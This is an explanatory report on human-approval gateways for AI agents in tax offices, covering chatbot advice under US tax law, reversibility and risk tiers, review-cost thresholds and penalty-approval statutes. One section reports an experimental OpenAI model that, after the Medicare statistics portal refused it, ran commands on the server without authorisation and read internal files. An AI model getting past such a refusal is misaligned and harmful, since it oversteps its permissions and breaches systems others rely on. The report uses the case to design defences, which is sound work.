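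On a plain reading, this rule does not cover a chatbot's advice, because the advice must come from an "officer or employee". Congress wrote that phrase in 1988, and the regulations that the IRS (1990) issued under the section repeat it. The chatbot's advice might meet other parts of the rule, since a typed question might count as a specific written request and the reply is in writing. A taxpayer could also argue, as Rivers did about the airline, that the organisation is responsible for whatever its chatbot tells people. But section 6404(f) makes relief depend on who gave the advice, and a Canadian tribunal's reasoning is not binding in the United States.

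The taxpayer has a stronger case if an IRS employee reads the agent's draft and sends it as her own reply, because the advice then comes from an employee. Holding an answer for approval could therefore give the taxpayer a protection that an instant answer lacks, even if the employee finds no mistakes.

Spoken answers carry even less weight, because section 6404(f) covers only written advice. In July 2026 the US Tax Court decided *Matto v. Commissioner*, a dispute over interest on unpaid tax. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Limitations of Interest Abatement Claims Under I.R.C. § 6404(e)(1)* interprets the decision as showing how narrow interest relief is and how little a taxpayer can rely on wrong oral advice from IRS staff. A wrong answer from a telephone voicebot would presumably help the taxpayer no more than one from IRS staff.

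### Lookups that disclose

Reading can do harm even if the agent never tells anyone what it found. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had trouble getting the information and then took unauthorised actions to reach material that was not public. The model targeted the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures from Australia's national health insurance system.

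The task required only lookups. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal refused the agent certain information and the agent then chose to "scale the fence". OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model got the server to run commands by submitting them, without logging in, through the page where the public requests reports. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, adds that the model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and changed the server by writing a small test file to it.

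The direct damage seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the agent had opened "both public and non–public files", the portal held non-sensitive statistics, and investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information. Marles called the impact relatively minor. Even so, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

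It is less clear what the model saw. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of the month, A News, citing OpenAI's public statement, was reporting that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. Credentials matter more than most data because whoever reads them may be able to act with them. A gateway should therefore block agents from reading them, even though fetching a settings file that contains them looks like any other lookup.

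Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, which found it in August while reviewing past training and testing runs and told the agency about a month later. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. An unauthorised read can be harder to notice than an unauthorised payment because it leaves no gap in the accounts and may leave only a log entry that nobody checks.

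An agent in a tax office could cause a similar problem without hacking anything. If its login can open every account, it can read the file of a taxpayer's former husband as easily as her own. The disclosure happens when the file enters the conversation, and nobody can undo it once she has seen it.

### Letters that start a clock

An office can change a person's legal position by sending a letter. Section 6404 contains several examples. If the IRS makes a final decision not to cancel interest on a tax debt, an eligible taxpayer can ask the Tax Court to review it, but only within 180 days of the date the IRS mailed the decision. An agent that told the taxpayer to count from the day the letter arrived would give her too late a deadline.

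Under another provision in the section, if an individual files an income tax return on time, the IRS generally has 36 months to send a notice stating what extra tax the person owes and why. If it misses that date, interest and certain penalties stop building up until 21 days after it sends the notice. For example, if the 36 months end on 15 April and the IRS sends the notice on 1 June, the charges pause until 22 June. Exceptions include fraud and tax that the person reported but did not pay.

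A similar rule applies when the IRS pays a refund by mistake. It must waive interest on the refund until the day it demands repayment, unless the taxpayer helped cause the mistake or the refund was above $50,000. So in an ordinary case, interest can start only once the IRS sends a demand letter.

An agent that sends one of these letters changes what someone owes, or how long they have to contest it, without editing the ledger. If the letter goes to an old address, much of the 180 days could pass before the taxpayer learns of the decision. Even a letter with no legal effect can lead an employee to act, and in some legal systems a recommendation that staff routinely follow may itself count as a decision.

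### What the gateway should check

A gateway handles only tool calls, and a chat reply is ordinarily just text the model produces. The first change is therefore to make replying a tool call, so that every answer to the public passes through the gateway before anybody reads it. But a live help desk could not operate if the gateway held every reply, so the gateway needs to distinguish general information from answers about a person's own case.

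The Canada Revenue Agency told Global News that its generative AI chatbot gives only general information about the agency's programmes and does not handle individual files or personal tax situations. The IRS, by contrast, has chatbots and voicebots that let people ask about their own accounts, including refunds, balances due and payment plans.

The Canadian limit is easy to enforce for data, because a chatbot without a tool for opening tax files can't disclose one, whatever a user types. It is harder to enforce for questions, because a user can make a general question personal by describing her own move, income and dependants before asking what she can claim. The limit would not have helped Moffatt, because the chatbot in that case misstated a general policy. For general answers, the safer design is to have the agent quote the current text of an official page and have the gateway block any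 reply whose quotation doesn't match that page. The reply itself should give the correct version, so that customers don't have to follow a link to find it.

Answers about a person's own case should be divided further. A balance or refund status is recorded in the ledger, so after an identity check the gateway can compare the draft reply with the record and let it through if they match. Advice about whether the taxpayer qualifies for relief, or when her appeal is due, involves judgement, so the agent should prepare it for an employee to send. This takes time, and a late answer can also do harm if the deadline is tomorrow. The agent can give the official text at once, explain that a personal answer will follow, and mark the case as urgent.

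For lookups, the gateway should limit both the purpose and the volume. A question about a duplicate payment justifies reading that taxpayer's payment history, but not her medical expense claims or anyone else's account. The purpose has to come from the case system, because an agent that supplies its own could repeat one planted by an attacker. Volume limits can catch misuse that a purpose rule misses. If an employee normally opens a few accounts for each case, the gateway can hold an agent's request for the twentieth. The office has to base the limit on its own work, since a fraud investigation may need hundreds of accounts.

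The Medicare portal suggests two further rules. After a system refuses a request, the gateway should block all other routes to the same information until a person has reviewed the case. Agents should also query public databases through narrow tools, with fields such as region, year and type of medicine, because a tool that accepts free text could carry instructions to the server. These rules would work only if the organisation running the agent had adopted them and the agent had no other connection to the internet. The agency that owns the website still has to protect it, because it cannot rely on somebody else's gateway.

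Sending a letter is a commit, however harmless its content, and the registry should also cover letters that another action triggers. In some systems, closing a case may automatically mail the decision, so a call that seems only to change a status also starts the time limit. Before such a letter goes out, someone should check the address, the date, the amount and the reasons for the amount. The reasons matter legally because a notice without them might not end the pause on interest.

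Finally, the office should keep the exact text of each question and answer, with the time, the official passages the agent used and any links it showed. In *Moffatt*, the customer's own screenshot proved what the chatbot had written. Under section 6404(f), a claim depends on what the taxpayer asked, what information she provided and what reply she received, so a record of the answer alone would not be enough. The office also needs to know which version of the model produced the answer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the record that US agencies keep for judicial review. It would document the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system behind an official action. The saved conversation would add what the system told a particular person. These conversations also contain personal information, so the same limits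 on purpose and volume should apply to any agent that reads them.

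## How are approval levels set?

The registry shows which actions need a check, and an approval level defines the check. The level specifies the class of action it covers, the evidence required, who may approve, and what happens if nobody answers. A rule that omits one of these is easy to satisfy without a proper check. If an office's only rule is that "refunds need approval", a trainee could release 50,000 dollars after reading one sentence from the agent, and a request that nobody opened might wait indefinitely or go through by default.

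### What raises a level

An organization needs less protection before an action it can undo. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in computer security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because an organization can recover from a reversible error.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how well the earlier state can be recovered. A call with no effect may run freely. If the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, it may act and then notify someone. If it can only compensate for a mistake at a known cost, it must ask first or draw on a budget that someone approved in advance. If recovery depends on another person or an outside process, it must ask every time. If nothing can recall the effect, the agent may never act on its own authority. Calls that the system does not recognise fall into this last class.

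Their test for exact restoration requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A wrong address in a taxpayer's file fails the last condition as soon as the tax office mails a letter to it.

An undo command can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a later edit change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later edit in all four test files. In a ledger, restoring Monday's balance on Thursday could erase a payment that arrived on Tuesday. An office should therefore call an action reversible only after testing the undo with later changes in place.

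The amount of money is the easiest factor to check because it is usually an argument in the tool call. The relevant figure is the loss if the action is wrong. This may be smaller than the payment if the organization can recover part of it, or larger if recovery is expensive.

An action's effect on a person's rights needs its own entry, because the amount of money involved is a poor guide to it. A 40-dollar penalty may put a trader on a list of late payers, and refusing a benefit costs the office nothing. General schemes tend to leave this factor out, so a tax or benefits office has to add it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the scale of potential harm, but none measures what a decision does to the person it concerns. Credit decisions appear only on a supplementary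 checklist that helps to choose controls but does not affect the risk tier.

The approval level should depend partly on how many people an action affects, because one call can change many records. A tool that corrects the interest on 4,000 accounts may move only two dollars on each, but a mistake would make all 4,000 accounts wrong. The gateway should assess such a call by the total amount, here $8,000, as well as the amount per person.

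Finally, the approval level rises when the agent has little basis for an action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human review for novel and low-confidence actions as well as irreversible ones. But an office has to measure confidence for the whole decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that a reliable score for each small piece of text does not guarantee a reliable score for the document. If a model reads each of 20 fields on a form correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads the whole form correctly only about 82 per cent of the time.

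### Why the strictest factor should decide

If an office averages its scores for each factor, harmless features can offset a dangerous one. Deleting a case file may involve no money, concern only one person and follow a clear instruction, but those low scores don't reduce the harm of losing the file.

Liu and colleagues avoid this with what they call a critical dimension. They score each dimension from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 would look safe by its average, which is only 1.17. They also use an average to separate low risk from medium, but it never changes the result. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, and any such score already rules out the low tier.

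Their rule is less useful for a gateway because it rates whole agents. An agent that handles regulated data scores 3 for data sensitivity, so every tax-office agent that opens taxpayer files would land in the top tier, even one that only explains balances. The strictest factor should decide the level of each action, and the office should fit the scale for each factor to its own work.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* reaches a similar result by joining its conditions with "and" or "or". An agent may act without human involvement only if the action is easy to undo, its consequences are small, an independent check exists, and no attacker can shape the inputs. A person must approve the action if its consequences are serious or it is hard to undo, provided there is time for an informed review.

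*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle at runtime in a controller for work such as insurance claims, lending and benefits. Each relevant rule produces a response, such as allow, escalate or deny, and the controller uses the most restrictive one. Adding a rule can therefore raise an action's level but never lower it, which makes the rule set safer to maintain.

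Using only the strictest factor to set the approval level can miss a serious risk that comes from several moderate factors together. A change of bank details and a modest refund are each routine, but a refund to an account that the taxpayer added yesterday is a common pattern in fraud. The office can write separate rules for such combinations and still apply the strictest rule.

Approval may not be enough for the worst cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that if a harm is irreversible and larger than the firm is willing to bear, neither monitoring nor an undo procedure can be sufficient. The firm must then either withhold the permission from the agent or use a separate process that involves no agent and has its own authorisation.

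### Where published schemes disagree

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide for customers who build agents, describes three tiers of oversight. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. AWS recommends encoding the tiers as policies at the gateway and filtering out policy violations automatically so that reviewers see only ambiguous cases. The guide leaves customers to decide what counts as medium risk.

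*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) defines four levels of authority an agent can hold in a given area of finance: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In lending, an agent would retrieve credit data at the first level, recommend terms at the second, issue terms that a person has approved at the third, and approve, deny and price loans itself at the fourth. The same model can work at any level, but the firm must keep more evidence as the agent's authority increases. These levels suit a bank deciding what an agent is for, but they are too coarse for a gateway because they don't account for the size of the loan.

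The most exact scheme comes from Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, who adapts insurance methods to agents. A program sorts each action into one of seven classes, using the tool's specification and never the model's description of what it is doing. It applies these tests in order:

1. If the action binds a third party outside the system's control, such as the recipient of an email, it is an external commitment.
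2. If it moves money, it is high-value or low-value, depending on a fixed cap for that line of business.
3. If it overwrites or removes existing data, it is destructive when the change cannot be reversed and a modification when it can.
4. If it only adds data, it is an additive write, and if it changes nothing, it is read-only.

Read-only actions, additive writes and low-value payments run as proposed. For other actions, the system substitutes a safe step. It does a dry run of a modification, computing and recording the change without applying it. It only logs a proposed destructive action, drafts a high-value payment for human approval, and escalates external commitments to a person.

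When an action is held, a substitute such as a dry run preserves the agent's work. An officer who opens a dry run of an address change sees the old and new addresses side by side and can apply the change without starting over.

In Chen's system, an action in the higher classes can still run without a person's approval. The program makes a conservative estimate of the reserve needed for the possible loss and allows the action if the remaining budget covers that reserve. It uses the substitute if the budget is too small or the contract requires review. Waghmare and Sufi would not let an agent take an irreversible action on its own authority, whatever the budget.

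| Scheme | What it sorts | Small refund | Email to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Actions, by impact and reversibility | Depends on the customer's own rating | Depends on the customer's own rating |
| Han | An agent's authority in each area of finance | Depends on the agent's level, whatever the amount | Depends on the agent's level |
| Chen | Actions, by fixed tests | Runs if it is within the cap | Runs if the budget covers it, otherwise goes to a person |
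| Waghmare and Sufi | Calls, by how well the earlier state can be recovered | At best compensable, so the agent asks or uses an approved budget | Irreversible, so never on the agent's own authority |

AWS allows notification for medium-risk actions in general, while Waghmare and Sufi allow it only if the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is safer for an office, because a notice is of little use to an officer who cannot reverse the action.

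Chen's tests have the same gap as MCP's destructive hint when applied to a tax penalty. A penalty only adds a row to the ledger, so a tax office could class it as an additive write. If the office classes it as a money action, a penalty below the cap is low-value. Either way, it would run without review. It becomes an external commitment only if the office decides that it binds the taxpayer as a third party. Chen designed the classes for databases, refunds, shops and airlines, so an office that imposes duties on people should give penalties their own class.

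An office cannot copy another organisation's limits. Chen calculated that the reserve the system needed before it would release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 across four test environments. Chen did not test how different monetary caps would change the results.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is hard to maintain. In its own pattern, deny rules apply first, allow rules second, and everything else goes to a person.

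Asking for approval less often interrupts fewer harmless runs but can let more attack actions proceed without review. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where different policies would have asked for approval. A policy that asked before every write would have interrupted the model 1,895 times across 1,209 harmless runs and asked before 18 of 29 identifiable attack actions. A policy that asked only before high-severity actions would have interrupted the harmless runs 1,087 times, 43 per cent less, but asked before only nine of the attack actions. Nobody answered these hypothetical requests, so the figures show how many attack actions a person would have seen, not how many they would have stopped.

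### Who may approve

Standing is a person's or agent's authority to take a particular action in a particular case. A login shows that someone can operate the tool, but not that they have this authority.

Bhadane and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented application for commercial property insurance. The property is worth $8.2 million, so the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter's approval. A program extracts three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines from the documents. The agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. A junior underwriter reads the summary and approves. An ordinary access check would accept this, because the junior has access to the tool and the record contains an approval. The controller rejects the approval because the junior lacks standing, and routes the case to a senior underwriter.

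The authority check can depend on the size of the exposure, the jurisdiction, the product, any delegation and the separation of duties. A tax office could keep a similar table of the taxes each officer handles, the largest refund the officer may approve, and the date any temporary delegation ends.

The response to a failed check should depend on why it failed. If the approver lacks standing, the controller escalates to someone more senior. If a document is missing, the controller requests it, since a senior officer couldn't judge any better without it. If no one may take the action, the controller denies it. Bhadane and colleagues tested the design only on 42 cases that they wrote themselves, with no live agent, so it is unclear how often real approvals lack standing.

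The junior underwriter's mistake also concerned evidence. AWS recommends that a review request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the task history, so the reviewer can decide quickly. The underwriter had the agent's reasoning, but it was misleading. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires reviewers to see the evidence and form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This is slower, so an office might reserve it for penalties and refusals. For smaller payments, the office could show the ledger entries above the agent's summary.

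For decisions that people may contest, the approval level should also specify what evidence the office keeps after the decision, including the model version, the policy version and the data the agent received. In a credit experiment, Han found that a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal.

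### Two people for one action

Dual control means the person who requests an action cannot also approve it. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties uses the same idea, but an agent makes it harder to tell who made the request. Suppose an officer asks an agent to draft a refund for her brother's company, and the request appears in her own approval queue. The log shows the agent as requester and the officer as approver, although she filled both roles.

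The gateway should therefore record who instructed the agent and exclude that person from the list of approvers. An officer who edits the draft, for example by raising the amount, should also be excluded, because she has now prepared the action. If the agent works through a queue with no individual requester, the office can exclude the staff who configured it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly recommends that reviewers be separate from the team that builds or operates the models.

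Many approval prompts provide no dual control, which requires approval from a second person. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents run scientific computing jobs under the user's own identity, and the same user confirms each submission. That works for a researcher using her own computing allocation, but in a tax office it would let one person move public money.

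A second agent doesn't count as a second person. Two agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, and one that reads the other's summary may adopt its errors. Whether a model can replace a human reviewer in some cases depends on measured error rates, but running as a separate program doesn't give it an office's legal authority.

Dual control does not prevent collusion, and it takes a second person's time. An office can require one independent approver for ordinary cases and two for the largest.

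Actions that change the controls need the strictest treatment. In Pegasus AI Studio, an agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change to its own settings could loosen its permissions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* always reserves such decisions for people, including changing the limits on what an agent may do and switching off a control. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for scoring agents in finance, has the head of the business line assign each impact score and the chief risk officer countersign it. This dual control prevents a manager under pressure to clear a backlog from lowering the approval levels alone.

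### When nobody answers

A held request can expire because the reviewer is ill, busy or on holiday. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide agent rules, the system either terminates the action after a timeout or keeps holding it. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. By contrast, one of the oversight levels in *Recursive Governance* lets an action go ahead after a timeout if nobody has intervened.

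If an action runs automatically when the reviewer doesn't respond, the approval request is only a notification. Attackers also have a reason to flood the queue, since an overloaded reviewer would let more actions through. For penalties, refunds and disclosures, an unanswered request should go to a second officer and stay on hold until someone decides.

Holding an action for approval can also do harm. A benefit claimant may need the payment this week, and a delayed refund may cost the office interest. Each approval level should therefore set a time, well before the legal or practical deadline, at which an unanswered request moves to another approver. The agent should also tell the person that the case is waiting for approval.

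Some actions, such as stopping a suspicious refund that may be paid out tonight, can't wait even an hour for approval. In such cases, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would either let the agent act within narrow limits set in advance or not automate the action. Its example of something an agent may do alone is a block that expires automatically. The agent could pause the refund until the next working day and put the case at the top of an officer's queue. UPA lists permanently blocking a bank account among the actions that need approval, and the difference is that this block doesn't expire.

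### Deriving a money threshold

For ordinary payments, an office can calculate the amount above which a review is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and c the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the office pays c and still loses L whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Review is cheaper when:

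c + p(1 − d)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives:

p·d·L > c, or L > c / (p·d)

If the agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time, reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors and a review costs 3 dollars, the threshold for review is 3 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about 214 dollars. Reviewing 10,000 refunds of 100 dollars would cost 30,000 dollars and prevent about 14,000 dollars of losses. If the refunds were 500 dollars each, the same reviews would prevent about 70,000 dollars of losses.

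The formula is a version of a standard result. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the basic cost-loss model, in which review is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss the fault would cause. That model assumes a perfect reviewer and would set the threshold here at 150 dollars. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* allows for errors that remain after review, and its condition reduces to the formula above if the reviewer may miss errors but never adds any.

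The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs, all of which are illustrative here:

| Change from the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $214 |
| The agent is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time | $857 |
| Reviewers catch 35 per cent of errors | $429 |
| A review costs $15 | $1,071 |
| The office recovers half of each wrong payment | A payment of $429 |
| The agent is wrong half the time, as it might be when the request came from a suspicious document | $9 |

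The last row shows why one threshold can't serve every case. An attacker who knows the limit will stay within it, as with the planted refund in the revenue department scenario, which was exactly at the limit. The gateway should apply the ordinary threshold only if the payment goes to an account already on file and the instruction comes from a trusted source.

An office also needs to estimate p. If it reviews only large refunds, it never finds out how often the small ones are wrong. Checking a random sample of small refunds after payment shows how often they are wrong and may expose a pattern of fraud. To estimate d, the office can slip known errors into the reviewers' queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests. This estimate could differ a good deal from 70 per cent.

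### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers sometimes refuse correct actions. If f is the chance that a reviewer refuses a correct action and K is the cost when that happens, review pays when:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

If f is 3 per cent and K is 20 dollars for the extra correspondence, the threshold rises from 214 to about 256 dollars. If a wrongly refused claimant has to borrow money to pay her rent, K is much higher, and she bears most of it.

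The case for review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost to the reviewer's time, because each minute spent on one draft delays every task behind it. On this view, an office should review less when the queue is long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers as becoming less reliable as requests accumulate. Lowering the threshold then sends more cases to review, which reduces d and undermines the calculation that justified the lower threshold.

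Letting more payments through in a busy week may be sensible if the only risk is money. Doing the same with penalties is a bad idea, because a taxpayer's protection would depend on the length of the review queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier. When requests exceed that maximum, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

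The formula also treats each action separately, although an error can spread when later actions build on it. Darapaneni and colleagues include this in a model of how many actions an agent should take without review. They let the expected harm of an unreviewed action, h, grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews, at a rate β. If h is lower than the review cost c<sub>r</sub>, the best share of unreviewed actions is:

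a* = (c<sub>r</sub> − h) / (2βh)

In the paper's example, harm per action is a third of the review cost. The simple formula would recommend no reviews, but when errors spread, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The parameters are again assumptions, and the model does not identify which actions to review. Small actions can also add up to a large one even when errors don't spread, and no threshold on single payments will catch that.

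The formula's most serious omission is harm that has no price. A wrongful penalty may cost the office little, because it can cancel the debt and apologise, but the taxpayer has lost sleep, hired an accountant and perhaps paid money she did not owe. A wrongful refusal appears as a saving in the office's accounts. If L measures only the office's losses, the formula recommends no review of the decisions that hurt people most. Counting the person's financial loss helps, but 150 dollars matters far more to a benefit claimant than to a large company, so counting it equally for both still gives the poorest people the least protection.

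The office should therefore apply the formula only to payments it might make by mistake, and use the rights factor for penalties, refusals and disclosures. Under the strictest-factor rule, a small amount then never removes the need for a person to decide.

### Levels for a revenue office

The table lists possible approval levels for the hypothetical revenue office, with 214 dollars rounded down to 200. A statute may require a stricter level than the office would choose.

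| Action | Evidence | Who may approve | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $200 to an account on file | Duplicate payment in the ledger | No one beforehand; staff check a random sample later | Does not apply |
| Refund above $200 | Ledger entries, identity check and the taxpayer's request | An officer whose limit covers the amount and who did not prepare it | A second officer receives it, then it stays on hold |
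| Change of bank details | Confirmation through a phone number or address already on file | An officer who is not handling a refund for that taxpayer | The old details remain and any refund waits |
| Waiver of a penalty | The taxpayer's reasons and the rule that allows a waiver | An officer with authority over that penalty | A second officer receives it before the next collection date |
| New penalty | Facts supporting each condition, and the taxpayer's reply or proof that the time to reply has passed | An officer with penalty authority, plus a second above a set amount | The office does not post the penalty |
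| Correction to many accounts | Dry run, checked sample and tested undo | The head of the unit and the manager responsible for the ledger | The correction does not run |
| Change to an approval level | Audit results and the reason for the change | The accountable manager and the risk officer | The old level remains |

Approval levels need review when the system changes. Han argues that a firm should renew an agent's authority whenever its model, its arrangement of agents or the evidence the firm retains changes materially, since the original tests may no longer describe the agent. In the formula, p changes when the model does. After an update, the office can set the refund threshold low, sample heavily for a few weeks, and raise the threshold once the results justify it.

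## Which decisions does the law reserve for a person?

An office sets most approval levels itself, but statutes set the level for some actions. In the United States, most tax penalties need a supervisor's written approval, and the largest refunds cannot be paid until a report has gone to a congressional committee. European data protection law restricts decisions about individuals made without human involvement. A gateway has to enforce these rules even when the office's own calculation favours skipping the review, because an otherwise correct penalty can be invalid without the required approval.

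Legislators wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed, thinking of either an officer who exercises judgement or a program that applies a formula. An agent is software, but it can weigh a taxpayer's excuse, and courts have said little about how to treat agents.

### Penalties under US tax law

Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code (*Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*) bars the IRS from assessing a penalty, which means formally recording it as owed, unless the immediate supervisor of the individual who made the "initial determination" or a designated higher-level official personally approves it in writing. Congress added the rule in 1998 because it feared that IRS examiners were threatening unjustified penalties to push taxpayers into settling.

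The rule does not require approval for additions to tax for filing late, paying late or underpaying estimated tax, or for any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". That phrase determines whether an agent could issue a penalty on its own.

The leading case is the U.S. Tax Court's *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (2019), in which IRS software handled a Minnesota couple's case almost from start to finish. Document matching showed that they had underreported their income. A program then computed $13,832 in unpaid tax, added a 20 per cent penalty of $2,766, and sent a letter inviting them to reply. They did not answer, so the program issued a notice of deficiency, which lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court before paying. No IRS examiner had reviewed the penalty.

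Judge Albert Lauber held that the penalty was exempt from supervisory approval. A formula in the statute determines whether the penalty applies and how large it is. An individual owes it if the understated tax exceeds $5,000 or 10 per cent of the correct tax, whichever is greater, and the rate is a flat 20 per cent. Lauber also reasoned that Congress was worried about penalties being used as bargaining chips, and that a penalty no human had reviewed could hardly be used that way.

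In December 2024 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) turned this into a general definition. Under its *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), a penalty is automatically calculated, and so exempt from supervisory approval, if an IRS computer program automatically generates a notice proposing it. The exemption ends if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the next formal step. The rules apply to penalties assessed on or after 23 December 2024, and the resulting section, *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties*, was still in the federal code in August 2026.

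### Does an agent calculate a penalty or judge it?

The wording of the regulation favours an exemption for agents, because a notice that an agent drafts and mails with nobody involved is generated automatically by a computer program. The IRS also argued that when no individual made the initial determination, there is no immediate supervisor who could approve it. That argument applies equally to agents and matching programs.

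But the statute exempts penalties that a computer has calculated, and many penalties require more than calculation. A negligence penalty depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to follow the law. An agent that reads her letters and concludes that she was careless has judged her conduct, and there is no formula to check that judgment against. Lauber's reasoning relied heavily on the formula, so it gives little support for exempting a penalty like this one. Courts also don't have to accept the IRS's definition because, as Caputo notes, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of law.

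No court appears to have ruled on a penalty that an agent proposed. The safer reading is that a penalty is exempt from approval only if a fixed formula determines both whether it applies and its amount. An ordinary program can apply such a formula, so an office doesn't need an agent for those penalties. The gateway should require approval for every other penalty.

The regulation has a troubling gap when a taxpayer objects to a penalty. The penalty loses its exemption from supervisory approval only if an "IRS employee" considers the objection. If an AI agent reads and rejects the objection instead, the penalty stays exempt on a literal reading, and the taxpayer has less protection because the IRS automated more of the work. One commenter worried that the IRS might ignore a taxpayer's reply. The IRS cited its policy of giving "full and fair consideration" to evidence against a penalty, but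 maintained that supervisory approval would be impossible if a reply were ignored, because no individual would have made a determination.

How an agent sorts taxpayers' replies can determine whether a supervisor must review a penalty. In an example in the regulation, a taxpayer answers an automated notice only to ask for more time, then sends nothing further. The penalty stays exempt from supervisor review because the request did not challenge it. If an agent mistook a confused, half-finished objection for a request for time, the taxpayer would lose the right to that review. The gateway should therefore send every reply to an employee unless the reply clearly asks only for more time.

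### Who approves, when, and how carefully

An agent's draft can also make it unclear whose supervisor must approve a penalty. Suppose an examiner asks an agent to review a file, and the agent suggests a negligence penalty. Under the regulation, the individual who first proposed the penalty to the taxpayer or a supervisor made the initial determination, and informal suggestions don't count. In one example, a supervisor emails an examiner to add a penalty "if the math checks out". The examiner checks the facts and sends the report, and she still counts as the one who proposed the penalty.

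By analogy, the examiner who adopts the agent's suggestion makes the initial determination, and her supervisor must approve it. A gateway that asks only the examiner to click "approve" records her proposal but not the required approval. The statute thus requires a form of dual control, and the second person must have the authority to approve. The regulation defines an immediate supervisor by duties, as someone responsible for reviewing the other person's penalty proposals. The gateway therefore needs a current record of who reviews whose penalties, which a list of job titles may not show.

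The IRS and the Tax Court disagree about how late a supervisor may approve a penalty. The regulation allows approval until the IRS mails the notice of deficiency or, for penalties that the Tax Court can't review in advance, until the IRS assesses them. The Tax Court has instead required approval before the IRS first formally communicates a definite decision to assert the penalty, typically in a letter giving the taxpayer 30 days to respond. Three federal appeals courts have rejected this rule, but the Tax Court has continued to apply it in cases from several other regions.

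The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. Bloomberg Tax's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Court declined to hear the case of Bernard Swift, a Texas physician who wanted it to settle the meaning of section 6751(b). A gateway can avoid the dispute by requiring approval before any letter proposing a penalty is sent. The agent can prepare the approval request along with the letter, so the earlier deadline adds little work.

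The form of the approval matters much less. Any writing that the supervisor intends as approval is enough, including an electronic one, and it needs no signature or set wording. In an earlier case a court accepted a stamp. The IRS declined some commenters' request to require digital signatures with timestamps, but conceded that these may be good practice. A gateway should record the approver's name and the time anyway. When an individual contests a penalty in court, the IRS has to produce evidence that it obtained the approval.

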